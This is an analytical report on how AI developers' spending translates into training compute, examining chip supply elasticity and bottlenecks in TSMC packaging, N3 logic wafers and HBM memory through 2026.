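# Chip Supply and Vendor Margins: How Much Compute AI Spending Can Buy

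## How do forecasters turn AI spending into training compute?

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and the largest models take more than 10²⁶ of them. Developers train models on accelerators, chips built for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, so forecasters want to know how much compute developers will have in a few years. Developers seldom announce the size of future training runs, but their spending plans are easier to find, so a common method is to convert planned spending into compute.

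### The standard formula

The conversion is one line of multiplication:

> training compute = hardware spending × performance per dollar × utilisation × running time

Performance per dollar, or price-performance, is a chip's peak number of operations per second divided by its purchase price. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the chip reaches in practice.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) applies the method to the largest training run of each year up to 2030. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI trends.) It starts with the Nvidia H100, which costs $24,000 to $48,000 including its share of servers and networking, and has a peak of roughly 1 to 2 quadrillion operations per second, depending on the number format. The starting values for the run are a utilisation of 20 to 60 percent and a length of 100 days. For example, a $10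 billion cluster at $40,000 per chip holds 250,000 H100s. If each chip has a peak of 1 quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second and runs at 40 percent of it, the cluster performs 10²⁰ operations per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The spending figure and the price per chip have to cover the same things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator sales, records the price of the chip alone, and servers, networking and buildings add substantially to that. A forecaster who divides a company's total capital expenditure by the price of the chip alone will overestimate the number of chips.

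Past growth in spending and price-performance closely matches past growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard shows the cost of frontier training runs growing 3.5 times a year and price-performance growing 1.49 times. Multiplied together, these give growth of 5.2 times a year, close to the measured 5 times for training compute, though some of the agreement is luck because the three trends don't cover exactly the same years. Another Epoch AI analysis splits compute growth into three factors: the performance of each chip rose about 1.4 times a year, the number of chips 1.7 times and the length of the run 1.5 times. A developer can lengthen a run without buying anything, but the other two factors depend on what chip factories can deliver.

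For a past training run, the formula holds by definition, because price-performance is the amount of compute the buyer got per dollar. To predict future compute, forecasters have to assume a future price, and they usually extend the past trend. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030 and assumes that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Forecasters who do this assume that a buyer can get any quantity of chips at the trend price, so that doubling the spending always doubles the number of chips.

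Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the cost of small compute purchases as proportional to their size. It puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000, which works out to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year for each dollar. For the world as a whole, it assumes that costs rise faster than quantity because of bottlenecks in the semiconductor supply chain.

### One order, from developer to equipment maker

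An AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the models and decides how much compute it wants. Both rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which buy accelerators and install them in data centres. The cloud company orders accelerators from a chip designer, usually Nvidia, which sells the finished product but owns no factory. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators. The designer sends its blueprint to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the computing part of the chip on silicon discs called logic wafers and then joins it to memory in a packaging process called CoWoS. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the computing die, and is made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC and the memory makers in turn depend on equipment makers, above all ASML in the Netherlands, the only producer of the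 extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a wafer.

An accelerator needs all of these parts, so output grows only as fast as the slowest stage, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* points out. A cloud company that doubles its budget gets twice as many accelerators only if TSMC has enough wafers and packaging capacity and the memory makers have enough HBM.

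A customer turned away by one supplier often cannot buy from another. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each stage of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares, which reaches 10,000 when there is a single seller. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000. Akimitsu adds that an upstream input is usually a small share of the final product's cost. This bears directly on the spending formula, because a higher input price barely changes the product's cost, while a missing input stops production.

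Companies along the chain also have to order long before they sell. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had climbed to $540 billion by November 2026, more than four times its revenue for the quarter. Even so, SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the August results that supply constraints would last at least through the end of fiscal year 2028, in January 2028.

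### Chips sold, chips installed, and who gets them

A year's spending buys that year's new chips, but developers train on everything installed, including chips bought in earlier years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. *GATE* calculates the installed stock by adding new purchases and subtracting depreciation, which it puts at around 30 percent a year.

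Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of it, some 13 million H100-equivalents, was less than a year old by the end of the year. A bad year for new chip sales would therefore affect total compute more than a bad sales year affects the total stock in most industries, where the installed stock is large relative to new sales.

It also matters whether a forecast covers the whole industry or one buyer. OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by the same Epoch AI estimate, or 10 to 15 percent of what was running worldwide. A developer of that size can grow substantially by taking a larger share, even in a year when total output is fixed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* separates the two sources of growth, projecting that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold by December 2027, with a factor of about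 10 from growth in the world's stock and a factor of about 4 from a larger share of it. Growth in the world's stock depends on how many chips factories can make, while a larger share for one company only requires other users to end up with a smaller one. The standard formula can therefore hold for one developer, who pays the trend price for chips that somebody else would have bought, and still be badly wrong for all developers together.

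### What a doubling of spending buys

How badly it fails depends on how much supply responds to price. Economists measure this with the supply elasticity, *e*, the percentage rise in quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of AI's demand for electricity, uses the same measure to work out how data centres affect power prices. The harder it is for generators to produce more, the more extra demand raises the price.

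Take one fixed chip design. Let *P* be its price, *Q* the number sold in a year and *S* what all buyers together spend on it. If the elasticity is constant, then

> Q = A × P^e

where *A* stands for the industry's capacity, meaning how much it would supply at a given price. Spending is price times quantity:

> S = P × Q = A × P^(1+e)

Solving the second equation for *P* and putting the answer into the first gives

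> Q = A^(1/(1+e)) × S^(e/(1+e))

With capacity fixed, quantity is therefore proportional to spending to the power *e*/(1+*e*), and price is proportional to spending to the power 1/(1+*e*). The table shows the results for a doubling of spending. The elasticities are illustrative, not estimates for the chip industry.

| Supply elasticity | Exponent on spending | Change in compute bought | Change in price |
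| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | none | +100% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | +15% | +74% |
| 1 | 0.5 | +41% | +41% |
| 4 | 0.8 | +74% | +15% |
| unlimited | 1 | +100% | none |

The bottom row shows the standard formula. Even with an elasticity of 4, which seems high, the increase in compute is a quarter smaller than expected. *GATE* produces a similar curve by making the cost of rapid expansion rise with more than the square of the quantity added. For very fast growth, this amounts to an elasticity below 1.

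The effect on the installed stock is slightly milder. Suppose the industry starts with 20 million H100-equivalents, bought 13 million last year, and doubles its spending on the same design. At the trend price, it would add about 26 million and end the year with 46 million. With an elasticity of 0.25, it would add about 15 million and end with 35 million, roughly a quarter less. These totals ignore chips that wear out or are retired.

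All of this assumes sellers who take the market price as given and decide only how much to make, as a wheat farmer does. But Nvidia and TSMC are dominant sellers that choose their prices. Strictly speaking, a dominant seller has no supply curve, so the true outcome can differ from the table in either direction. The seller may charge more than the curve implies, or it may hold its price down and decide which customers get the chips, which the industry calls allocation.

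Allocation causes a different error in the forecast, because some of the planned money never gets spent. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that long-term contracts often lock up wafer and memory capacity, so that more of it is "unavailable at any price". A forecaster who converted the industry's whole planned budget into compute would therefore overstate the compute, even with an accurate price.

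### Short run and long run

A single elasticity is a simplification, since the supply response depends on how long suppliers have to adjust. In the short run, roughly one to three years, they can run existing factories harder or reassign them to other products, but new factories can't yet produce. According to CNAS, TSMC ran its 3-nanometre production lines at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100 percent from late 2025, partly by delaying maintenance, and chip designers outbid smartphone makers for production slots. Supply looks quite elastic while there is idle or reassignable capacity. Once that runs out, the elasticity drops and stays low until new factories open.

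Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes on AI, takes compute capacity to be tripling each year in his blog post *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*. He splits the tripling into 1.4 times from better chips, 1.2 times from new factories and 1.8 times from wafers that used to go into other devices. He wrote the post under a two-hour limit, so the split is a rough estimate. If it is approximately right, the largest contribution, the shift of wafers to AI, has to end because AI's share of wafers can't exceed 100%.

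Patel also considers the objection that people who predict scarcity have a poor record. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, bet that a basket of metals would become more expensive over the decade to 1990, and lost. Patel answers that the supply of compute is much less elastic than the supply of metals, and that compute has fewer substitutes. That seems reasonable for the next few years, but the comparison with metals gets stronger over a longer period, since high prices pay for new factories.

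According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of accelerators sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. This doesn't show that supply is elastic, because part of the growth comes from factories decided on years earlier and new designs already under way, and would have happened without the latest increase in budgets. The elasticity covers only the extra chips that extra money brings. In the equation above, earlier investment shows up as a larger *A*. If capacity and spending both double, quantity doubles at an unchanged price and the standard formula is exactly right. The formula overstates compute when spending grows faster than the capacity suppliers had prepared.

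### How better chips hide a shortage

Price-performance is a chip's performance divided by its price, so a large enough gain in performance can hide a rise in price. Suppose a new chip does twice the arithmetic of the old one with the same wafers and memory, but a shortage raises the price per chip by 40 percent. Price-performance still rises by 43 percent (2 divided by 1.4), which looks like a healthy trend that a forecaster might well extrapolate. With ample supply and an unchanged price, price-performance would have risen by 100 percent.

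The historical record is compatible with this. Epoch AI adds up the performance of all accelerators sold in each quarter and divides by what buyers paid for them. In constant dollars, performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. It grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. By the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance as in early 2023. A dollar spent on H100s bought only 1.25 times as much, as their price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 before adjusting for inflation, so most of the gain came from new designs. The series uses a single price over time for every chip except the H100 and its close variant the H200, so it would not show an increase in a Blackwell chip's price after launch.

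Rents for an old chip are a cleaner signal, because improvements in design can't explain a rise in them. The H100 is the same chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, so its rent should fall as better chips arrive. But the rent rose by around 30 percent between November 2025 and April 2026, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, because customers who couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones. CNAS also finds that the H100 costs more to rent in 2026 than it did several years earlier. The 30 percent rise is good evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't reliably show how much extra the buyers of new chips were paying, because rents react faster than purchase prices and many large buyers have contracts at older rates.

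## How do packaging and logic wafers limit accelerator output?

Because every accelerator needs computing dies, HBM stacks and a slot on a packaging line, output is the smallest of the three quantities that these inputs allow:

> accelerators = the smallest of: good dies ÷ dies per chip; HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip; packaging slots

For example, suppose a chip uses two dies, eight HBM stacks and one packaging slot, and suppliers can deliver the following in a month (the figures are invented):

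| Input | Monthly supply | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators it allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing dies | 1,200,000 | 2 | 600,000 |
| HBM stacks | 4,400,000 | 8 | 550,000 |
| Packaging slots | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 |

Packaging limits output to 500,000 accelerators, leaving 200,000 dies and 400,000 HBM stacks unused. Adding 20 percent more dies does not raise output. Adding 20 percent more packaging capacity makes room for 600,000 accelerators, but output rises only 10 percent, to 550,000, because the HBM runs out. Extra spending buys more compute only if it adds to the scarcest input, and only until another input runs out.

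Defects reduce output further. Packaging comes late in production, so a failed package usually destroys the good dies and memory inside it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components accounts for this loss. If 5 percent of the 500,000 packages fail, 475,000 accelerators remain, and the failures waste 50,000 dies and 200,000 HBM stacks.

Minor parts can also limit output. The market research firm TrendForce reports in *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) that delays in securing critical components left Google and other large buyers short of materials and held back their products. Nvidia had early on reserved wafers, packaging, circuit boards and even the special glass cloth used in substrates.

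### How CoWoS works

In CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) packaging, TSMC places the computing dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the rest of the server.

An ordinary package has no interposer, so signals between chips travel through the much coarser wiring of the substrate. Each HBM stack exchanges data with the computing die over more than a thousand lines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging can't fit connections that densely. A designer could use ordinary packaging and memory instead, but the computing dies would then spend much more of their time waiting for data.

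TSMC makes interposers on 12-inch wafers, separate from the logic wafers, so analysts measure CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. The number of accelerators per wafer depends on the package size, which engineers give in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 8.6 square centimetres. A 12-inch wafer has the area of about 82 reticles.

TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that 5.5-reticle packages are in volume production. About 15 would fit on a wafer with no wasted area, and fewer fit in practice. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with around 10 large computing dies and 20 HBM stacks. At most about 6 of these would fit on a wafer. Forecasts that convert CoWoS wafers into chips using today's package size will therefore predict too many chips, though each larger chip will do far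 more arithmetic.

### How much packaging capacity TSMC has

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. The first four rows of the table below are estimates that Epoch AI collected from TrendForce and the industry publications SemiWiki and DigiTimes. The 2027 row is weaker evidence because Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes the number to market chatter.

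| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Analysts' estimate |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Analysts' estimate |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Analysts' estimate |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Analysts' forecast |
| During 2027 | at least 200,000 | Market rumour |

The midpoints imply growth by a factor of 2.6 in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 1.4 in 2026. But Jun He, who runs TSMC's packaging business, said in August 2026 that capacity had nearly doubled in each of the past three years. Either he was counting from 2023 to 2025 or the analysts' forecast for 2026 is too low.

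TrendForce reported in April that TSMC planned to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60 percent in 2027. That would raise the capacity forecast for the end of 2026 to at least 145,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, so reaching the rumoured 200,000 would require faster growth than TrendForce described. That is still possible, because Chen puts the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, so tools ordered in July 2026 could arrive by the spring of 2027. TSMC has announced the larger package for 2028 but no production volume.

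### From packaging to memory, 2023 to 2025

Packaging was the main limit on accelerator output from 2023 until early 2025, followed by memory for most of the rest of that year and logic wafers in 2026. The evidence for 2024 and 2025 comes mainly from Epoch AI, which estimated the share of the world's supply of each input that went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest accelerator designers.

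Epoch AI estimated the wafers, HBM and packaging used for AI chips by multiplying each designer's quarterly chip sales by the amount each chip needs, allowing for defects. It dated this use earlier than the sales, because TSMC finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold and packaging takes place about eight weeks before. It also added chips that the designers had built but not sold. Nvidia, for example, reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers, and these had used packaging and memory without adding to anyone's compute.

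Finally, it divided consumption by total supply. It estimated packaging supply by drawing a straight line between the year-end estimates in the table above, and logic supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each chip generation by an estimated price per wafer. For example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 each comes to about 400,000 wafers.

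In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the four designers accounted for over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers (the 3- to 5-nanometre generations). In a later version of the model, the shares are 87 percent for CoWoS, 90 percent for HBM and 10 percent for logic.

Almost all CoWoS and HBM goes into AI chips, so AI designers would take most of it even in a glut, and changes in their share are better evidence of a shortage than a high share alone. The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity faster than their demand grew, and their share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97 percent at the end of 2025, as memory became the scarcer input.

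The quarterly figures are rough. In the first quarter of 2025, estimated consumption was so close to estimated supply that in many runs of Epoch AI's simulation, designers used more packaging than existed. The unused share includes not only spare capacity but also packaging used by designers Epoch AI doesn't track, and errors in its estimates. The annual totals are more reliable. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000.

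The total can also hide a shortage of one type of packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a newer version, CoWoS-L, which had lower yields at first. According to industry reports, stocks of the older CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply.

### Why logic was the softer limit

TSMC's advanced logic lines were also busy in 2025, but mostly with chips for phones, PCs and networks. AI chip designers could get more wafers from that capacity without waiting for a new factory.

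Suppose the four designers had wanted to make 50 percent more accelerators. They already used 10 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers, so they would have needed another 5 percent, or about one in eighteen of the wafers that went to everyone else. They would also have needed roughly another 43 percent of CoWoS capacity, but they already used 87 percent, which left at most 13 percent. Most of the extra packaging would have had to come from new lines.

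The four designers could also afford to outbid phone makers for logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that they spent $52.1 billion on chip components in 2025, including only $7.0 billion on logic wafers. Paying twice as much for every logic wafer would have raised that total by 13 percent. Phone makers would struggle to match that price because their customers are more price-sensitive.

TSMC, however, considers more than price when it allocates wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes TSMC as a kingmaker that gives AI customers priority over consumer electronics. AI chips are larger and need more complex packaging, so TSMC earns more on each one, and they account for most of its growth. AI designers can therefore gain wafers without visibly outbidding other customers, so wafer prices alone may not show how much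 capacity has moved.

### Accelerators move to N3

In 2025, most accelerators, including Blackwell, used TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes. The newer N3 lines mainly made chips for phones and PCs, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four AI designers together.

In 2026, the main accelerator families converged on N3. Chiam and colleagues list Nvidia's Rubin (the successor to Blackwell), Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3. AMD had already moved with its MI350. The processors and network chips that surround the accelerators in a server also switched to N3. In Chiam and colleagues' model, AI takes just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

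These shares aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10 to 12 percent for 2025. Epoch AI counted accelerators alone, as a share of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, while the SemiAnalysis figures cover only N3 and include the surrounding chips, so part of the jump comes from the change in definition. N3 is still the relevant supply for Rubin, because TSMC can't make a chip designed for N3 on a 5-nanometre line without a redesign.

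Patel noted that the shift of wafers to AI has to end, and on N3 there will soon be few left to shift. If every other customer gave up its N3 wafers, AI could get about two thirds more than planned in 2026, but only about 16 percent more in 2027, when it is already due to use 86 percent of them. A forecaster who assumed that accelerator output would respond to spending as strongly in 2027 as it did in 2025 would overestimate the compute.

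TSMC was slow to prepare for this demand. The AI buildout began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's capital expenditure did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years because it lacked space in cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house its machines.

TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it is adding three N3 factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and shifting work between process generations where it can. The Arizona plant should begin volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

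TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to N3, which adds N3 capacity sooner but removes capacity that AI customers still need. Blackwell uses the 5-nanometre family, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. TrendForce expects world N3 capacity to overtake 5- and 4-nanometre capacity by the end of 2026, but the 86 percent forecast for 2027 already accounts for TSMC's additions.

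### How many accelerators phone wafers could make

Phones are the largest remaining source of N3 wafers for AI. Chiam and colleagues put smartphone chips at 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026 and worked out what AI designers could make with part of them:

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Additional Rubin GPUs | Or additional TPU v7s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
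| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

Rounding probably explains why five times the wafers give seven times the GPUs in the Rubin figures. The 25 percent case gives 6.4 Rubins per wafer, and at that rate the 5 percent case would give 0.14 million Rubins.

Even so, 6.4 is low. Epoch AI says that a logic wafer produces dozens of usable accelerator dies, and a Rubin has two large computing dies, so a wafer should be enough for at least twelve Rubins. The N3 processors and network chips in a Rubin system may account for part of the gap. The estimate of 0.1 million could therefore be too low by a factor of about two.

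Neither version would change the market much. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Moving 5 percent of a year's phone wafers to TPUs would add less than half that number.

How many N3 wafers phone makers give up depends on phone sales as well as AI budgets. In March, phone makers had ordered enough chips for slight sales growth, but rising memory prices were making phones more expensive, and Chiam and colleagues saw signs that sales would fall by just over 10 percent. If phone makers cancelled 10 percent of their N3 wafers, AI designers could make about 0.28 million more Rubins, assuming the same rate as in the 25 percent case.

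TSMC's results for the second quarter of 2026 fit this pattern. Smartphone revenue fell 4 percent from the previous quarter, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20 percent. These figures cover every chip generation, so they don't show how many N3 wafers shifted from smartphones to high-performance computing.

Accelerators need HBM and CoWoS packaging as well as logic wafers. Phone chips use neither HBM nor CoWoS, so phone makers that release wafers free up no supply of either. Each wafer that moves to accelerators adds to the demand for both.

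### Is packaging still a bottleneck?

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote that CoWoS packaging was tight but easing, and that logic wafers had become the main limit. They reasoned that TSMC plans its packaging around its N3 supply, since packaging lines are useless without dies.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, sounded less relaxed in July, when he said that packaging supply was so tight that it limited customers' growth. *TSMC Welcomes Intel's EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (TrendForce, 2026) and *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, DigiTimes, 2026) both report his remarks.

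Both descriptions can be right. If TSMC builds just enough packaging capacity for the wafers it expects to make, both will run at full capacity, and a small surprise, such as an unexpected shift of wafers from phones to AI, can change which one is scarcer. Expanding only one of them then adds little to accelerator output.

In August, Jun He said that TSMC hadn't fully met demand for CoWoS but was getting very close. A month later, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still reported a shortage of all three.

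Broadcom's statements are mixed on whether supply limits its shipments. In September, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company could ship significantly more chips but doubted that customers could install them in time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). He also said the forecast would rise if Broadcom secured more supply.

Broadcom CEO Tan said in October that capital would be the biggest constraint, according to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*. If he is right, more money would buy more chips, so the standard formula works better than the shortages suggest.

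By December, the emphasis was back on supply. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* says Broadcom is short of wafers, optical components and circuit boards. It also lists CoWoS packaging as a constraint and forecasts pressure on wafers and packaging through 2027 and 2028. The article quotes nobody from Broadcom, so it is weak evidence on its own.

TSMC provides better evidence. *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026), published on 7 December, reports that Wei blamed a shortage of chipmaking tools for TSMC's maxed-out wafer supply. He made a similar complaint in June, according to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026), although TSMC's finance chief told investors in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion. Together, these reports suggest that logic wafers are a tighter limit than packaging at the end of 2026,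 but that packaging has little spare capacity.

### Alternatives to TSMC

Packaging is easier than logic wafers to buy from companies other than TSMC. Specialist assembly firms such as ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor already do some CoWoS work. Nvidia used Amkor to package H200s for China. TrendForce expects this outside capacity and TSMC's expansion to ease the shortage slightly by 2027.

Intel's alternative, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), replaces the interposer under the whole package with small pieces of silicon embedded in the substrate where neighbouring chips need to connect. Chiam and colleagues say that Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU are adopting EMIB to different degrees, and TrendForce cites reports that Nvidia may use it for Feynman, a future GPU.

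Intel's packages seem large enough. Intel says its latest version, EMIB-T, already supports systems of more than 6 reticles and will support more than 12 by 2028, not far behind TSMC's plan for 14. But Intel has yet to show that it can produce them in the volumes that AI designers need, and Wei warned that ramping up a new technology takes time.

Wei nevertheless welcomed EMIB, because customers who can package their chips elsewhere can buy more of TSMC's wafers. Outside packaging increases accelerator output only while TSMC has wafers to sell. If N3 wafers are the scarcest input, extra packaging from Intel or Amkor adds no accelerators.

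EMIB also does not relieve a shortage of substrates, because Intel's bridges sit inside the substrate and an EMIB package needs one just as a CoWoS package does. Jun He named memory and ABF substrates, the type that advanced packages use, as bottlenecks for the next few years.

Logic wafers are harder to replace. Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, though TSMC will also make them, and the US government backs Intel, but TrendForce judges that both companies remain behind TSMC at 3 nanometres. It adds that most designers finalise a chip one to three years in advance, so a designer who committed to Samsung or Intel at the start of 2027 would probably get the first chips between 2028 and 2030.

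## Why does memory limit accelerator output?

An accelerator reads the model's parameters and much intermediate data from memory at every step, and HBM delivers them fast enough to keep the computing dies from sitting idle. HBM stores data the same way as ordinary DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers, and its three makers also produce most of the world's ordinary DRAM.

HBM is fast because its connection is wide. The wires to memory leave a computing die along its edges, where space is limited. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel compares what fits along about 13 millimetres of edge. One stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 gigabits per second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes per second. DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in current servers,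 has 64 to 128 lines in the same space and carries 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, so HBM4 is 20 to 40 times faster.

Dwarkesh Patel asks whether accelerators could use ordinary DRAM, since an AI agent that works for hours in the background may not need fast memory. Dylan Patel replies that much of the chip's arithmetic capacity would go unused, and that customers pay most for speed. He estimates that Anthropic could already sell its Opus model at a quarter or a fifth of the price by running it at about half the speed. He thinks it doesn't because nobody wants a slow model. A long shortage might change customers' minds, but designers finalise chips one to three years ahead, so a switch to ordinary DRAM would bring little relief in the short run.

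### How makers build a stack

A memory maker prints DRAM dies on a wafer, etches thousands of vertical holes through them and fills the holes with metal. It then grinds the dies thin, stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die that communicates with the processor, and bonds the layers. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a hypothetical 98 percent chance of surviving, 85 percent of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 78 percent of twelve-layer stacks would.

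A stack without defects can still be too slow. Nvidia wanted each HBM4 line to carry about 11 gigabits per second, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that memory makers found that speed hard to reach at acceptable yields, with Micron behind the other two. A higher speed requirement shrinks the usable supply even if makers process the same number of wafers.

Lowering the speed requirement lets more memory qualify. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that Nvidia cut the memory bandwidth of its Vera Rubin system by 13 percent so that more HBM4 would qualify. The source is a company blog, so the evidence is weak, but it is plausible that Nvidia would trade bandwidth for supply. If the cut started from 11 gigabits per second, the new requirement would be about 9.6.

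Yields seem to have improved during 2026. Micron said in June that its HBM4 yields were ahead of expectations (S&P Global, 2026). In October, SK Hynix said that its HBM4 yield had beaten the plan and that it had raised the target, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Memory makers have an interest in describing their yields favourably, but if both companies are right, wafer capacity is likely to limit output for longer than yields do.

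### The trade-off with ordinary DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafer capacity, and HBM uses far more of it per bit. The holes and the wide connection take up room on each die, and failed stacks waste good dies. Chiam and colleagues put the ratio at roughly three to one, rising to nearly four to one with HBM4 and higher still with HBM4E, which follows in 2027. Micron's operations chief also says the ratio is more than three and increases with each generation. *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung expects larger dies and more metal wiring layers to raise it again in HBM4E and HBM5.

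SemiAnalysis's demand figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of all DRAM bits in 2026. At a ratio of three it would need 22 percent of the wafers, and at a ratio of four, 28 percent. Take an industry with 100 wafers, 25 of which go to HBM at the three-to-one ratio:

| Change | Wafers for HBM | Wafers for ordinary DRAM | Ordinary DRAM given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 25 | 75 | – |
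| Same HBM bits, ratio rises to 4 | 33 | 67 | 11% |
| 50% more HBM bits, ratio stays at 3 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 17% |
| 50% more HBM bits, ratio rises to 4 | 50 | 50 | 33% |

The move to HBM4 thus reduces other users' memory supply by a ninth, even if AI gets no additional bits. Growth in total output can offset some of this loss. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20 percent in both 2027 and 2028, with supply still short of demand.

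AI also needs ordinary DRAM. Each Vera processor in Nvidia's new servers has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor. There is one Vera for every two Rubin GPUs, or 768 gigabytes per GPU, so if memory makers moved all their wafers to HBM, there would be too few servers for the accelerators.

### More memory per chip, fewer chips

Designers keep adding memory to each accelerator. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 (Blackwell Ultra) has 288. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin to have about as much as the B300, and Rubin Ultra, the next version, to have roughly four times as much. AMD's MI400 has 50 percent more memory per chip than its MI350, and Amazon's Trainium3 moves from eight-layer memory stacks to twelve.

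The HBM supply divided by the memory per chip gives the maximum number of accelerators. Enough HBM for a million H200s makes only about 490,000 B300s, and enough for a million Rubins would make about 250,000 Rubin Ultras. Total compute doesn't have to fall, because the newer chips do more arithmetic, but a chip with four times the memory needs to do four times the arithmetic to keep total compute level.

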